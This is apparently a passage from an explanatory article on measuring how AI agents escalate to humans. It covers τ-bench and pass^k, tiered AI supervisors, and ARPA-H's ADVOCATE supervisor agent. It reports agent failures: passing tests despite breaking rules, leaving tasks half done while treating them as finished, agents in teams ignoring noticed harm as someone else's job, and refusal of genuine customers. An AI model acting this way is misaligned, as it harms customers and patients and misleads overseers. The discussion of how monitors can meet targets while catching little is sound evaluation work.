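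A second language model plays the customer from a script that the agent can't see. In one task the customer wants to change a basic economy flight. The airline's policy forbids that, so the agent must refuse and suggest cancelling and rebooking.

When the conversation ends, software compares the shop's or airline's database with the single correct result and checks that the customer got any information they needed. The agent's politeness doesn't affect the score. This makes scoring fast and objective, but an agent can pass even if it broke a rule, such as asking the customer to confirm a return before processing it.

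Yao and colleagues also introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of *k* attempts. If it succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* attempts. An agent that succeeds six times out of eight scores 75% for one attempt, 54% for two, 21% for four and zero for eight.

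This matters because a company handles the same kind of request many times. Hundreds of customers will report a broken kettle in slightly different words, and a shop that watches one perfect conversation in a demonstration learns little about how the agent will handle the others. The shop would also need to see repeated success to justify leaving a kind of request unreviewed.

The best model in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed 61% of the shop's tasks and 35% of the airline's. It completed fewer than 25% of the shop's tasks eight times in a row. If every task had been equally hard, a 61% success rate would have produced eight straight successes only about 2% of the time, so the agent must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others. A company that knows which tasks the agent handles reliably can leave those to it and send the rest to staff.

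The mistakes themselves show why escalation is hard. Yao and colleagues examined 36 of GPT-4o's failures in the shop:

- In 55%, the agent used a wrong detail or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information.
- In 25%, it chose the wrong action, often because it had misunderstood a rule.
- In 19%, it did only part of what the customer had asked for.

One customer wanted the address corrected on all their orders, but the agent corrected it on only one. An agent has no reason to ask a person for help when it treats a task as finished.

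The simulated customers didn't reliably catch such mistakes either. One accepted the lamp the agent recommended without checking its features. Another approved an exchange of one item without knowing that the policy allowed only one exchange per order, so a second item could no longer be exchanged. Yao and colleagues point out that real customers don't know a company's rules either, and shouldn't have to.

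### Newer tests and scores

Researchers have since made the tests harder, as *FraudBench* (2026) describes. In τ²-bench, the customer can also use tools, so the agent has to coordinate with someone who is making changes too. τ-Knowledge is set in a bank, where the agent must find the relevant rules in about 700 documents. According to *CAST* (2026), a paper on training such agents, another version, τ-trait, varies the customers' behaviour and adds telecoms and telehealth.

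The banking test is still difficult. Earlier in 2026, the best agents scored roughly 37%, according to figures from Sierra, whose researchers created τ-bench. Three models have since passed 50% on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking* leaderboard, led by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max with 51.3%. Newer models may have done better. A bank that let an agent scoring about 50% work without review would get about half of such requests wrong, unless it restricted the agent to the easier ones.

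Consistency has improved a lot since 2024 but still lags behind average success. On CAR-bench, a test of in-car assistants, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 67% of tasks in a single attempt and on 58% three times in a row. It was least consistent on the tasks more relevant to escalation, where it had to notice that something was missing or unclear. It succeeded three times in a row on 80% of ordinary tasks, but on only 48% of tasks that test whether it makes things up and 46% of tasks with an ambiguous request.

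A single success rate doesn't separate missed escalations from needless ones. If an agent in τ-bench hands over a return it could have processed, the database stays unchanged and the agent fails, just as it would if it had returned the wrong item. In a real shop, the needless handover would take a few minutes of staff time, while the wrong return would mean a refund and perhaps a lost customer. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaderboard partly addresses this by scoring consistency, predictability, robustness and safety separately from accuracy.

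*FraudBench* comes closest to testing escalation directly. Its callers try to trick the bank's agent, so the agent may need to refuse, escalate or leave a fraud check in place. An agent trained to do whatever the customer asks could do well on the older tests and badly on this one. A company should test its agent with both honest and fraudulent callers, because an agent that treated everyone as a fraudster would pass *FraudBench* but anger customers with genuine problems.

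### A hierarchy of AI reviewers

If neither rules nor the agent's own judgment is reliable enough, a company can add AI supervisors. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) models its supervisors on a hospital, where a nurse consults a doctor and the doctor consults a specialist.

One agent reads the case and decides what expertise it needs. Another assigns expert AI agents to three tiers, with at most three in the first, two in the second and one in the third. Each expert rates the risk as low, medium, high or critical, gives a confidence score, explains its reasoning and says whether to escalate. A single vote to escalate sends the case to the next tier, which can send it back. A final agent weighs all the opinions, and the system can request a human clinician.

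Kim and colleagues compared this with single models and other teams of agents on five safety tests, and it came first on four. In one set of results for medical triage, it scored 62%, against 57% for the next best method and 53% for a single model with no special instructions. Even with the extra checking, a case took 19 seconds with one of the smaller models and cost about a tenth of a cent, compared with $15 for the doctor in the earlier calculation.

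Removing the first tier did the most damage, and putting the strongest model there worked nearly as well as using it everywhere. If a company saves its best model for the hard cases, a weak first tier may never pass those cases on.

The system's average confidence was higher in the cases it escalated to a person than in those it didn't. It rated most cases with confidence above 0.9 as high or critical risk. A confidence threshold of 0.9 would have let those cases through without human review, so confidence should be only one trigger for review, alongside an estimate of how bad a mistake would be.

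The test with real doctors was small, with six doctors working through 20 triage scenarios. Their feedback raised the system's score from eight correct answers to 12, without making any correct answer wrong. The doctors themselves averaged 51.8%. If feedback were equally likely to fix or spoil an answer, all four changes would still be improvements one time in 16, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

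The triage test counts a decision as correct if it matches a specified ethical attitude, such as fairness or aversion to risk, when there isn't enough care for everyone. Its results are little evidence of whether a supervisor would stop the wrong renewal. The doctors agreed moderately well on whether a case had needed a human, but hardly at all on whether the system's final recommendation was appropriate. The published rates at which higher tiers sent cases back (15% from the second tier and 30% from the third) don't show how many of those cases should have been sent up.

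### The ADVOCATE programme

The US government is paying for a much larger test. ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds health research, wants an agent that manages heart failure between visits and can change some prescriptions by itself. A separate agent would supervise it. ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) states that the supervisor is meant to remove the need for clinicians to approve each output.

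The supervisor would read what the patient reports and what the first agent proposes. It would estimate how urgent the case is, how uncertain the agent's reasoning is, and the risks of acting or doing nothing. Then it would let the action proceed or send it to a clinician. If the agent's reasoning deteriorated, the supervisor could stop the agent and put it into a safe mode. ARPA-H requires that the two agents be developed and trained separately, partly so that the supervisor doesn't simply agree with the agent it is checking.

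The plan runs for 39 months, with independent evaluations starting at months 9 and 21. The first uses synthetic patients, and the second has people talk to the agents and compares the results with those of cardiologists. By then the heart agent should make serious errors in fewer than 3% of cases and choose the right urgency in more than 95%. The last 15 months would provide far better evidence than a concordance rate, because health systems would randomly assign patients to the agents or to usual care and count hospital stays, emergency visits, deaths from heart disease and other serious events.

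ARPA-H has since chosen the teams for the $62.7 million programme. Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc will build competing heart agents. Updoc's design keeps the conversation separate from clinical authority and checks each proposed action against rules written by clinicians. Stanford University will build the supervisor in three stages: a filter for unusual cases, a set of rules, and a slower agent that investigates what remains. Duke University and Kaiser Permanente will run the trials in their hospitals and clinics, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will do the independent evaluation.

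Stanford is the only team building a supervisor, so ARPA-H can't pick a better one if the first evaluation goes badly. The target for the second evaluation is for the supervisor to judge the heart agent's accuracy correctly more than 95% of the time. If that means the share of outputs judged correctly, and 3% of the agent's outputs are wrong, a supervisor that approved everything would meet the target with a score of 97%. The evaluators should therefore report separately how many wrong outputs the supervisor stopped.

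### Who is responsible in a team of agents

Adding more agents can even make a system less safe. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine on the same jobs, all using the same model. One job was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 a patient. They couldn't do both, so they had to choose which goal to favour.

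The team had one manager, who divided the work among eight programmers. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models, and five or less with the two weakest. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. So a clinic can't predict how a team will behave from how well the model does alone, or even from how a team did on another task.

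To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' logs. The teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, less likely to discover that it was missing sick patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did. Some agents noticed the harm but treated it as somebody else's job. These differences accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. On the news task, they consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

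The researchers had agents review each other's work, then review it specifically for safety, but neither approach consistently closed the gap. A group chat partly helped some models.

Teams did best when the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing the work, and also put one agent in charge of safety from start to finish, with permission to change anyone's work. A similar combination worked best when teams wrote consulting proposals.

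All five models came from Anthropic, and the agents were building software, not treating patients, but a clinic could divide work among agents in a similar way. Suppose one agent interviews the man on lisinopril, a second checks for interactions and a third sends the prescription. If he says that his heart has been fluttering, the first agent may note it and move on, the second may look only at the drug list, and the third may see only that both checks are complete. The clinic should make one agent responsible for the whole case and let it hold the prescription and call a doctor. ADVOCATE's supervisor has that power, unlike a reviewer who can only comment.

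### Looking at the cases nobody escalated

To find out how often a particular agent misses a case that needed a person, someone has to review a random sample of the cases it handled alone. None of these tests measures that rate, and it can't be worked out from the escalated cases either.

For example, at the medium threshold in the earlier table, the agent escalates 1,800 of 12,000 renewals in a year, and doctors find that 192 of those needed a doctor. The clinic reviews a random tenth of the other 10,200 and finds five that the agent should have escalated. That suggests the agent missed about 50, so it escalated 192 of the roughly 242 cases that needed a doctor, or about 79%.

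With only five missed cases in the sample, the true share could be from about 62% to 92%. That range is narrow enough to show that the threshold is too lenient for dangerous drugs, but not to compare two versions of the agent. A larger sample for the riskier drugs would help most.

Doctronic's contract already requires physicians to review 5–10% of renewals each month in the final phase. Renewals are the right group to sample, as long as some reviewers check the full medical record or call the patient.

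A shop can do the same more cheaply by contacting a random sample of customers whose requests the agent closed alone, including those it refused. It should ask them whether the problem was solved, because some will have given up without asking for a person.
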